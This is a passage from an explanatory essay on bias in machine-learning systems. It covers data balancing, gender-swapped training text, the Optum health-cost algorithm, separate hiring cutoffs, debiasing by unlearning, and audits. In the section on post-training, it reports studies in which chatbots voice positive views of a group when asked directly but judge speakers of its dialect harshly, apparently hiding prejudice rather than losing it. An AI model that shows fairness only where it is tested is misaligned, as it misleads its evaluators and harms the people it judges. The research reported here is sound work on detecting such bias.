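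The sales company directly controls one possible cause. If its managers divide the territories fairly and half of the Bs then meet the quota, equal error rates and predictive parity no longer conflict.

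## What happens when only the data are changed?

The developers of a hiring model can choose the data it learns from, even though they can't change how a company divides its sales territories. In June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about how much bias comes from the choice of data. The dispute began with PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. According to the online magazine The Gradient, someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face.

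Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. His example shows that data affect the result, but it doesn't show that other data would make the program fair, because the Senegalese version would fail white people. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to VentureBeat, she had recently said in a tutorial that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics.

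LeCun answered that he had never meant data were the only cause. He also listed the features, the model's architecture, the goal of its training and the way people use it as causes. But he thought data were the main cause in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw pictures or text, and that the most efficient remedy was to show a model each category equally often during training. Other researchers had already tried this data-only remedy on pictures, with discouraging results.

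El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in the exchange, objected that the goal of training matters too. A program that minimises squared error learns to produce an average, while one that minimises absolute error learns a median. Suppose a blurred image could equally well show any of ten faces, seven with a skin brightness of 80 and three with a brightness of 30. Minimising squared error gives the average, 65, while minimising absolute error gives the median, 80, so the three darker faces have no effect on the result. El Mhamdi expected absolute error to produce more Black faces, and in this example it does the opposite. But he was right that the same pictures can lead to different faces if the training goal changes.

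The argument was also about responsibility. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, complained that blaming the data lets designers avoid thinking about their own assumptions. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the controversy, separates the question of where bias enters a system from who is to blame for it. It agrees with LeCun's critics that bias can enter when people design an algorithm or build a model, as well as when they collect data.

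### The same data can give different errors

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, rejects what she calls the myth of the impartial model. She argues that accuracy for groups with few examples in the data can depend on design choices, such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover one person's record from the model. She also thinks changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, developers who want to repair data must know in advance which traits are linked to harm and have reliable labels for them, and they rarely have both.

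An earlier experiment supports her. Developers often shrink a model so that it can run on a phone, for example by pruning, which deletes most of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained programs to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men appeared in 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women in 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by half, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the share for women rose by 6%, from 4.1% to 4.4%.

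The original and pruned programs learned from the same pictures, so the data alone can't explain the change. However, pruning did not harm the rarer group more on every measure. The share of blond people the program overlooked rose more among women, from 19% to about 27%, than among men, from 63% to about 68%.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes conditions under which prejudice in the data makes a model prejudiced in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical CVs. A manager interviews them all but doesn't record how the interviews went. In each group, 50 people interview well, of whom 40 would do the job well, and 50 interview badly, of whom 10 would do the job well. The manager hires all the As but, out of prejudice, only the Bs who interviewed well.

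The company's records now show that 50% of the As and 80% of the Bs it hired succeeded. A model that uses only the CV and the group will rate Bs higher, and the more prejudiced the manager was, the larger the gap will be. If a developer assumed that the records were unfair to Bs and gave the successful Bs extra weight, the gap would widen. To choose the right correction, the developer has to know how the prejudice affected the records.

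### The best case for better data

Better data seem to have helped most in face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, and reported gaps in accuracy between groups. Hooker and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that facial datasets contained too few people with darker skin. Companies responded with new data. Prospect reports that IBM built a dataset partly from Bollywood films, and that programs trained on better data give better results on darker faces.

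More data should fix this kind of fault, because some people were missing from the training pictures and could be added without first settling what an ideal society would look like. But comparing a company's program before and after an audit doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because its engineers may have changed the model at the same time. The way a company collects pictures can also cause harm. Prospect reports an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people and give them $5 gift cards in return.

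Accuracy gaps have persisted in face recognition, a related task in which a program checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still tracks these differences by age, sex and race, in a table updated in March 2025. It separates false negatives, where a program fails to match two pictures of one person, from false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. False negatives depend strongly on image quality. If a shop's camera loses the detail in darker faces, adding training pictures may help less than replacing the camera.

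Slides by Grother on NIST's tests report broad gains in the technology between 2017 and 2026, but they also list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. A new algorithm built with better data does not help people whom an old one misidentifies.

Better data also can't correct how people act on a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to misidentification, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A more accurate program might have avoided the false match, but the police could also have avoided the arrest by checking surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

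### Equal numbers of men and women

LeCun's remedy of equal frequencies did poorly in an experiment that predates the dispute. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used two collections of pictures of people, COCO, which has labels for objects such as plates, and imSitu, which has labels for actions such as cooking. They trained programs to predict these labels but not the person's gender.

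They then trained a second program, which they call an attacker, to guess the person's gender from the labels alone. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If plates appear more often in pictures of women, the attacker can do better. Wang and colleagues call its success rate leakage and measured it for both the correct labels and the first program's predictions.

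A fair comparison has to allow for the first program's mistakes, since random mistakes would make gender harder to guess. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the predictions. They count any leakage in the predictions beyond that in the altered labels as bias amplification. They then discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women, and repeated the procedure.

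| Collection | Leakage from correct labels | After adding random errors | Leakage from predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the correct labels, but amplification didn't fall. Leakage from the predictions did fall, by seven points for COCO but only two for imSitu.

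Wang and colleagues think the cause is features that nobody has labelled. A collection can have equal numbers of men and women cooking while children appear more often in the pictures of women. If a program learns to connect children with cooking, it will predict cooking for women too often. The developers can't correct this imbalance because they have no record of which pictures contain children.

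Hiding the people in the pictures gave a similar result. Covering their faces lowered amplification for COCO only slightly, from 9.9 to 9.3 points. Covering their whole outline lowered it to 6.0 points, but also lowered the program's score on a standard accuracy measure from 53.8 to 48.7. Evidently, some of the clues to gender were in the rest of the picture.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Balancing cut COCO's training pictures from 22,826 to 6,156, so the balanced program had much less to learn from. The attacker also saw the program's numerical scores for each label, whereas the correct labels were only yes or no, so some of the leakage may come from small score differences that never change which label the program gives. Even so, the result is strong evidence that equal numbers of men and women in the training pictures do not guarantee that a program treats them alike.

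### Changing the text before training

Developers can balance text more thoroughly through counterfactual data augmentation. They copy a sentence such as "She cooked while the children played" and change "she" to "he" in the copy. Children then appear equally often with both pronouns, although nobody labelled the mentions of children. Only clues that the program doesn't swap, such as a name or a mention of pregnancy, stay out of balance.

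The best test of this method is to pretrain one model on the original text and another on the altered text, but most researchers can't afford to do this with large models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard or read. Each training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older, widely studied model. They found that existing methods of reducing bias had very similar results on the small models and on BERT.

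In the training text, words for men were about twice as common as words for women. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the text about 59% larger. The model trained on this text was slower to learn some grammar at first but ended up almost as capable as the original model, with clearly less bias. The result held when they repeated the training with four random seeds, which set a model's random starting point.

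A model can appear less biased because it is worse at language. Trhlik and colleagues compared nine small models and 16 standard ones and found that better performance correlated with more bias, at 0.83 and 0.75 respectively. They therefore trained another model on the original text plus an equal number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. Its performance fell as much as that of the model trained on gender-swapped text, but its bias fell only slightly. Most of the improvement therefore came from swapping the genders rather than from enlarging the text or weakening the model.

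Having a language model rewrite passages with a randomly chosen gender or race reduced bias more and also slightly improved performance. For example, a passage about Catherine and her purple ladybug became one about Cameron, referred to as "he". The rewriting changed 85% of the passages but changed race in only 6% of the passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about racial bias.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested the effect of removing toxic text. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias substantially and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the content of the deleted sentences affected the change in bias.

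In another version, the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added biases of its own. Another possible reason is that they told it to keep each sentence's meaning, so a crude insult about women drivers could become a polite sentence that still claims women drive badly.

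All of these findings rest on two bias benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and most of the items in both are faulty. Trhlik and colleagues averaged the two scores, which agreed only to a limited extent. Their controls make it unlikely that the results came merely from changing the amount of text. But the benchmarks measure which sentences a model assigns higher probability, not what it writes or what hiring decisions it would make. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger ones.

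### Changing the text after pretraining

Most companies train an existing language model further instead of pretraining their own, so they need to know whether better text can correct a bias that the model already has. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, using a collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles in which 72% of the gendered words referred to men.

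The researchers deleted 13,452 sentences that expressed strong stereotypes, then made two versions of the remaining data by replacing words for men with words for women in some sentences. For the basic version, a program changed half of the eligible sentences at random. For the careful one, a language model usually chose the replacement words and checked the results for grammar and factual errors. Men's share of the gendered words fell to about 62% in the basic version and 58% in the careful one.

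Görge and colleagues trained three existing models on these texts: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. As baselines, they used the original models, the same models after further training on the untreated text, and the same models after training on a version that other researchers had made gender-neutral, for example by changing "he" and "she" to "they".

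One of their tests was the RedditBias benchmark, on which the ideal score is 0. In another, which they designed, each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a…" 2,000 times, half for jobs stereotyped as female and half for jobs stereotyped as male. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, including women's share of the gendered words in the completions.

| Further training | RedditBias | Women's share, "female" jobs | Women's share, "male" jobs |
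|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 71% | 21% |
| Untreated text | −1.16 | 60% | 20% |
| Gender-neutral text | −1.47 | 55% | 23% |
| Basic swaps | −1.41 | 85% | 64% |
| Careful swaps | −1.55 | 74% | 47% |

In all three models, further training on the untreated text, which still had all its stereotypes, brought the RedditBias score closer to zero than training on either version with swaps. The improvement over the original model therefore came from further training, not from debiasing. If the debiased versions had been compared only with the original model, the swaps would have seemed to remove most of the bias measured by RedditBias.

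Further training changes a model in many ways. On HellaSwag, a test of general performance, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 60% to about 54% or 55%, whichever text it was trained on. Without the untreated baseline, a researcher can't separate these changes from the effect of the swaps. Görge and colleagues point out that many earlier studies lacked this baseline, so some improvements attributed to debiasing may have been ones that any text would have produced.

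The results on other benchmarks were mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, the untreated text gave the best score for Llama 3.1, but the versions with swaps did better for Llama 3.2. Görge and colleagues used a fixed random seed and reported a single score for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

For the job sentences, Görge and colleagues measure skew on a scale from 0, an equal split, to 0.5, where all the gendered words refer to one gender. The careful swaps cut Llama 3.1's skew from 0.29 to 0.03 for stereotypically male jobs. For stereotypically female jobs, where women were already in the majority, the skew rose from 0.21 to 0.24 with the swaps but fell to 0.10 with the untreated text.

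This happened because the swaps went in only one direction. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, each about a different engineer, and 100 more, each about a different nurse. Women make up 20 of the engineers and 80 of the nurses. If a program changes half of the men in each job to women, 60 of the engineers and 90 of the nurses are women. The gap between the two jobs' shares of women has halved, from 60 percentage points to 30, but nursing has become even more female. Trhlik and colleagues instead added a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which in this example would give 100 women and 100 men in each job.

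The careful swaps also narrowed Llama 3.1's gap between the two kinds of job from 50 points to 27, compared with 40 for the untreated text. So they weakened the link between gender and occupation while making the model write more about women overall. A company worried about stereotypes might call this progress, but one that wanted equal numbers of men and women in every job would be further from its target for nurses.

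### What a filter removes

Görge and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering toxic text out of the training data made models with 1.5 billion parameters produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. A platform that used such a model to moderate content could miss abuse.

Filters can also delete a group's own writing. Suppose a developer used Sap and colleagues' toxicity classifier to filter 2,000 inoffensive tweets, half in African American English and half in the English typical of white users. If the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the first half and 9.0% of the second, it would keep 537 tweets in African American English and 910 of the others, so the dialect's share would fall from 50% to 37%. The filtered text would look less toxic, but a model trained on it would have fewer examples to learn the dialect from.

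Trhlik and colleagues read 200 of the sentences their filter had flagged and found that the vast majority were toxic. That supports their conclusion about toxic text, but it doesn't show whether the filter's mistakes mainly affected one group. To find out, they would have to compare how often the filter flags harmless sentences in different dialects.

A filter for stereotypes can also remove sentences that reject them, because such sentences often have to repeat the stereotype. Görge and colleagues report that their filter has trouble with these sentences and flags many others by mistake. It could delete "It is a myth that women can't do mathematics" along with "Women can't do mathematics." They accept these errors for now, arguing that deleting too many sentences should not get in the way of reducing bias.

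### Bias that a test doesn't find

A change can also hide a bias from a test without removing it. Trhlik and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) for this criticism as it applies to word embeddings. Suppose a developer adjusts an embedding until "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". A test that compares those two distances will find no bias. But "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", so a program that uses the embedding could still group together jobs that people associate with women.

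Changes to training text can have the same weakness. Görge and colleagues cite work by Tokpo and colleagues, who found that methods such as counterfactual data augmentation often hid a model's bias instead of resolving it. The methods also had little effect on bias once developers had trained the model for a particular task.

The attacker that Wang and colleagues used is better suited to finding hidden bias because it can use any pattern in the output that reveals gender, not only the associations that a test's designers thought of. But an attacker can also succeed for harmless reasons, such as when a program correctly identifies that someone is wearing a tie and the attacker predicts that the person is a man.

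### When changing the data works

The stage of training at which the data are changed seems to matter. Trhlik and colleagues changed the text used to pretrain a model, and the model's bias fell. Görge and colleagues instead trained existing models further on 18.7 million tokens of altered text. Llama 3 had already learned from about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as many. Görge and colleagues suggest that such a small dataset may not override what a model learned in pretraining, and that deleting stereotypes from it may do little because the model has already learned them.

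The two experiments don't prove that timing caused the difference, because they also used different models and swapped words in different ways. Trhlik and colleagues found less bias after they trained existing models further on Wikipedia text plus copies with words swapped. But they describe no baseline trained in the same way on the unswapped text alone, so the extra training itself may explain some of the improvement. A better test would give one model the altered text during pretraining and an otherwise identical model the same text afterwards, then compare each with a model trained the same way on unaltered text.

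How well swapping words works also depends on the type of bias. Gender is relatively easy to swap, since "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he". Religion is harder because writers seldom mention it unless it is relevant, and changing one word in a sentence about a bishop's Easter sermon will not produce a sensible sentence about Islam. A person checked 100 decisions from each version of Görge and colleagues' method, including decisions to leave a sentence unchanged.

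| Trait | Correct decisions, basic version | Correct decisions, careful version | Fall in imbalance, careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 7% |

The careful version made better decisions about age and religion mainly by leaving most sentences unchanged, so it hardly changed the balance between groups. The basic version reduced the imbalance in religion by 47%, but nearly all the decisions the person checked were wrong. For traits like these, developers may have to find or commission new writing about the missing groups, which costs much more than running a program.

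Finally, a remedy that reduces bias on one measure may not reduce it on another. Görge and colleagues cite research by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in which reducing bias in word embeddings had no effect on bias in the programs that used them, or even increased it. A better StereoSet score is therefore weak evidence that a CV-screening tool will treat applicants more fairly. To test whether altered text has made its tool fairer, a company could give the same matched CVs to the original model, a version trained further on the unaltered text and a version trained further on the altered text. Only the difference between the last two would show the effect of altering the text.

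## What do remedies beyond the data achieve?

A company can keep the same data and change what a system predicts, how it learns, or how people use the result. The strongest evidence for changing what a system predicts comes from American health care, where the records were accurate but the software predicted the wrong thing.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Some American patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one example of this software. The company Optum made it, according to *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (KFF Health News, 2019). The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's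 race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the next year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors considered whether to offer it to the others in the top 45%.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

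Both findings are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation selected patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which real software would have to predict. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, each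 with a different target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

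Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending, which is a drawback if the aim is to save money.

The program's maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This changed the program's task and corrected no errors in the old cost records, which had none, although Obermeyer and colleagues describe it as changing the data. The 84% comes from a calculation on past records, so it doesn't show that hospitals adopted the new target or that more Black patients then got help.

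Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their data to protect patients' privacy, and later researchers have used it to look for ways to find or reduce the same bias with fewer resources. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool that compares possible prediction targets. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target.

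Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that developers who have no better target can sometimes improve a model by giving it less information. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but the second lives where the police arrest more people for the same conduct. The second person has probably committed fewer crimes, but a model that knows the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for them. A judge who reads the score as a measure of danger will be misled.

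In the health data, past costs play a similar role to the neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. It is hard to know which inputs to drop, because that depends on how each one relates to the true outcome, which developers in this position usually can't observe.

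### Constraints and separate cutoffs

A developer can also keep the target and add a fairness constraint, which makes the model pay attention to differences between groups as it learns. A common way to do this is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = errors + (weight × gap between groups)

Suppose a company trains a hiring model to minimize a total: the number of errors per 1,000 applicants, plus a weight times the gap in selection rates between groups A and B, in percentage points. One possible rule makes 100 errors and selects group A more often by 30 points. Another makes 130 errors and has a gap of 10 points. With a weight of 1, the totals are 130 and 140, so training chooses the more accurate rule. With a weight of 2, the totals are 160 and 150, so training chooses the more equal rule. By setting the weight, the company decides how many extra errors it will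 accept to narrow the gap by one point.

Blum and Stangl showed that a fairness constraint can recover the correct rule from some kinds of wrong labels. But a constraint can't make up for a badly chosen target. The health program already predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a constraint requiring this would have changed almost nothing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly points out that cost would have passed ordinary validation as a reliable measure.

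A company can set a separate cutoff for each group without retraining the model. Suppose 1,000 As and 1,000 Bs apply to the sales company for 700 posts. The model gives 500 As and 200 Bs an 80% chance of meeting the quota, and everyone else a 40% chance. With one cutoff, the company hires the 700 people with the higher score. To hire equal numbers from each group, it has to turn away 150 of those As and take 150 Bs with the lower score.

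| | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| As hired | 500 | 350 |
| Bs hired | 200 | 350 |
| Hired As who meet the quota | 400 | 280 |
| Hired Bs who meet the quota | 160 | 220 |
| Total who meet the quota | 560 | 500 |

The change gives jobs to 150 more Bs, of whom 60 meet the quota and 90 don't. It also denies jobs to 120 As who would have met it. But these figures assume that the scores are right. If managers had hidden half the successes of Bs like these 150, their real chance of meeting the quota would be 80%, and hiring them would not reduce the number of sales staff who meet it. This calculation doesn't address whether an employer may lawfully use separate cutoffs.

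Some scholars want remedies to go further than equal numbers. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Johnson, 2023) describes a proposal for "algorithmic reparation", in which a hiring tool would raise the scores of women and other people whom the technology industry has shut out. The proposal is an argument about what employers owe these applicants, and nobody has measured what such a tool would do.

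Separate cutoffs can harm the people they are meant to help when being selected isn't always a benefit. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give the example of lung scans, which can catch cancer early but can also lead to needless biopsies. One recommendation is to scan people whose estimated lung cancer risk is above 2%. In the paper's data, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people are above that cutoff.

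To scan 62% of every group, doctors would have to raise the risk cutoff for Black people to about 2.6% and lower it for Asian and Hispanic people to 1.2%. A Black patient with a risk of 2.3% would then miss a worthwhile scan, while an Asian patient with a risk of 1.5% would be offered one whose expected costs outweigh its benefits. Equalizing false negative rates causes similar problems, with cutoffs ranging from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people.

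This objection is convincing if the risk estimates are accurate and 2% is the right balance for everyone. It applies less well to hiring, where nearly every applicant wants to be chosen, and to any score that underestimates one group's needs, as the health program's score did.

Coots and colleagues prefer to judge a rule by its effects on patients. To illustrate, they used data on about 18,000 people to build two models of diabetes risk, one that used race and one that did not. The model that used race was much more accurate, but 94% of people would have received the same advice under both. Most people whose advice changed were close to the cutoff, where a scan or test does little net good or harm, so using race raised the overall benefit by only 0.2%.

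Simply deleting race from a formula can overcorrect. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same test results, and critics argued that this made them look too healthy to need specialist care or a transplant. Many hospitals responded by using the non-Black estimate for everyone. According to Coots and colleagues, that estimate usually understates Black patients' kidney function and may have led to inappropriate diagnoses. Researchers later developed an equation that replaces race with a second blood measurement, cystatin C, and is roughly accurate for both groups.

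### Post-training and hidden prejudice

Developers of chatbots use post-training to discourage racist and sexist answers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also removes prejudice that a model never states openly. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the speakers were like, without mentioning race. In one pair of texts, one speaker says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other says "I am so happy".

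The models chose among adjectives from a series of studies that have recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. When the models were asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback. Their top adjectives were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when the only clue was dialect. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in the earlier studies. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and, in murder cases, sentenced them to death more often. Further tests showed that a general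 bias against dialects or departures from standard English couldn't adequately explain the associations.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback taught the models to conceal racism rather than abandon it. Put more simply, post-training changed the answers to the questions it covered. People who rate a chatbot's answers can easily spot an insult to Black people, but they are much less likely to notice that the chatbot would have judged the same remark differently in another dialect.

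A similar gap appears in tests that don't involve dialect. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024) adapts a psychological test for associations people may not admit to. In the version about gender and careers, a model gets a shuffled list of work and family words and writes a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is the share of work words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. A model that follows the stereotype every time scores 1, and one that ignores it scores about 0. The models showed little bias when questioned directly, but on the test they showed significant bias for 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

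Asking a model to reconsider its answer can help expose bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a follow-up question led ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own word associations. This helps a person who thinks to ask, but not an employer whose software passes the first answer to another program.

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they reconsider without being prompted to. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for the 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with this reasoning turned off and on.

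| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison is the clearest because it uses one model, while the OpenAI comparison uses two different models. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. It also had no comparable effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the faintly negative sense of the word "cause". So the models that improved had probably not lost their associations in general. They may have detected stereotypes and avoided them, as post-training had trained them to.

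The dialect test was also repeated recently, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Three models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The effect size is the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard version as more articulate, with effects of 0.59 to 0.69. The effects for determination were below 0.2.

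The bias was usually larger when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the effects grew by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase when the prompt didn't name the dialect. In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect made the bias worse for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's small GPT-4 model. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they asked about African Americans as a group, and a model can learn to praise a group while still treating its dialect as poor English.

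As a remedy, Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Telling the model in the prompt to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended on the wording and varied from run to run.

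The models in these two repeats all came out in 2024 or 2025, so their scores may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The closest check on a wider range of models is Törnberg's study, in which all 19 rated writers of African American English as less employable. Developers have had more success with bias based on names. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, treated names evenly.

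### Unlearning and overcorrection

Another approach is to train a finished model to unlearn a stereotype. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences from StereoSet, one that follows a stereotype and one that reverses it. Training lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second. A further penalty keeps the model's predictions for unrelated text close to what they were.

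If this training continues for too long, the model starts to prefer the reversed stereotype. Liu and colleagues therefore check its score during training. When the model chooses the stereotype in fewer than 50% of the test items for a type of bias, they swap the two sets of sentences to train it in the other direction.

On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the share of items in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 67.7% to 51.7%. A measure of its general language ability fell by only 0.4 points, from 94.1. The method also lowered the gender score on CrowS-Pairs, which the model had not been trained on, from 60.3% to 49.6%.

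Rival methods without such a brake can overshoot. One simply trained the same Llama model on StereoSet's reversed sentences. The model's CrowS-Pairs score for gender fell from 60.3% to 40.1%, about as far below the ideal of 50% as it had been above it. Yet on StereoSet the model still preferred the gender stereotype in 69.1% of items, so the remedy seems to have gone too far on one benchmark and barely worked on the other. A second method, BiasEdit, reduced the StereoSet score for professions from 68.4% to 40.3% and lowered the model's language ability by 26 points.

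Liu and colleagues' result also depends on these two benchmarks, and most of their items are faulty. Stopping at 50% on StereoSet means stopping when the model is evenly split on questions like the one about Norwegian salmon.

Gao and colleagues found a preference for Black names in their experiment, which suggests that commercial chatbots may overcorrect too. If post-training caused this preference, developers could follow Liu and colleagues and look for the point at which it crossed zero, but they would need a measure close to the decision they care about.

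### People who check the system

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues could test how well this works, because enrolment in the extra-care programme depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

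The doctors could have done much better. If they had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black. If the hospital had ignored the cost score and enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%. The doctors saw information from each patient's records as well as the score. The result fits Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which people who screened CVs often followed a biased AI. Human review can catch an obvious error, but neither study suggests that it corrects a consistent bias.

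Audits have a better record of finding problems. The health-cost study was an audit, and it led the program's maker to test a new prediction target. It succeeded because the researchers had the program's inputs and scores as well as data on patients' later health. An auditor who could only compare predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other companies may not be as willing to cooperate. NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, concludes that algorithms should be open to public inspection so that outsiders can find biases and at least partly correct them.

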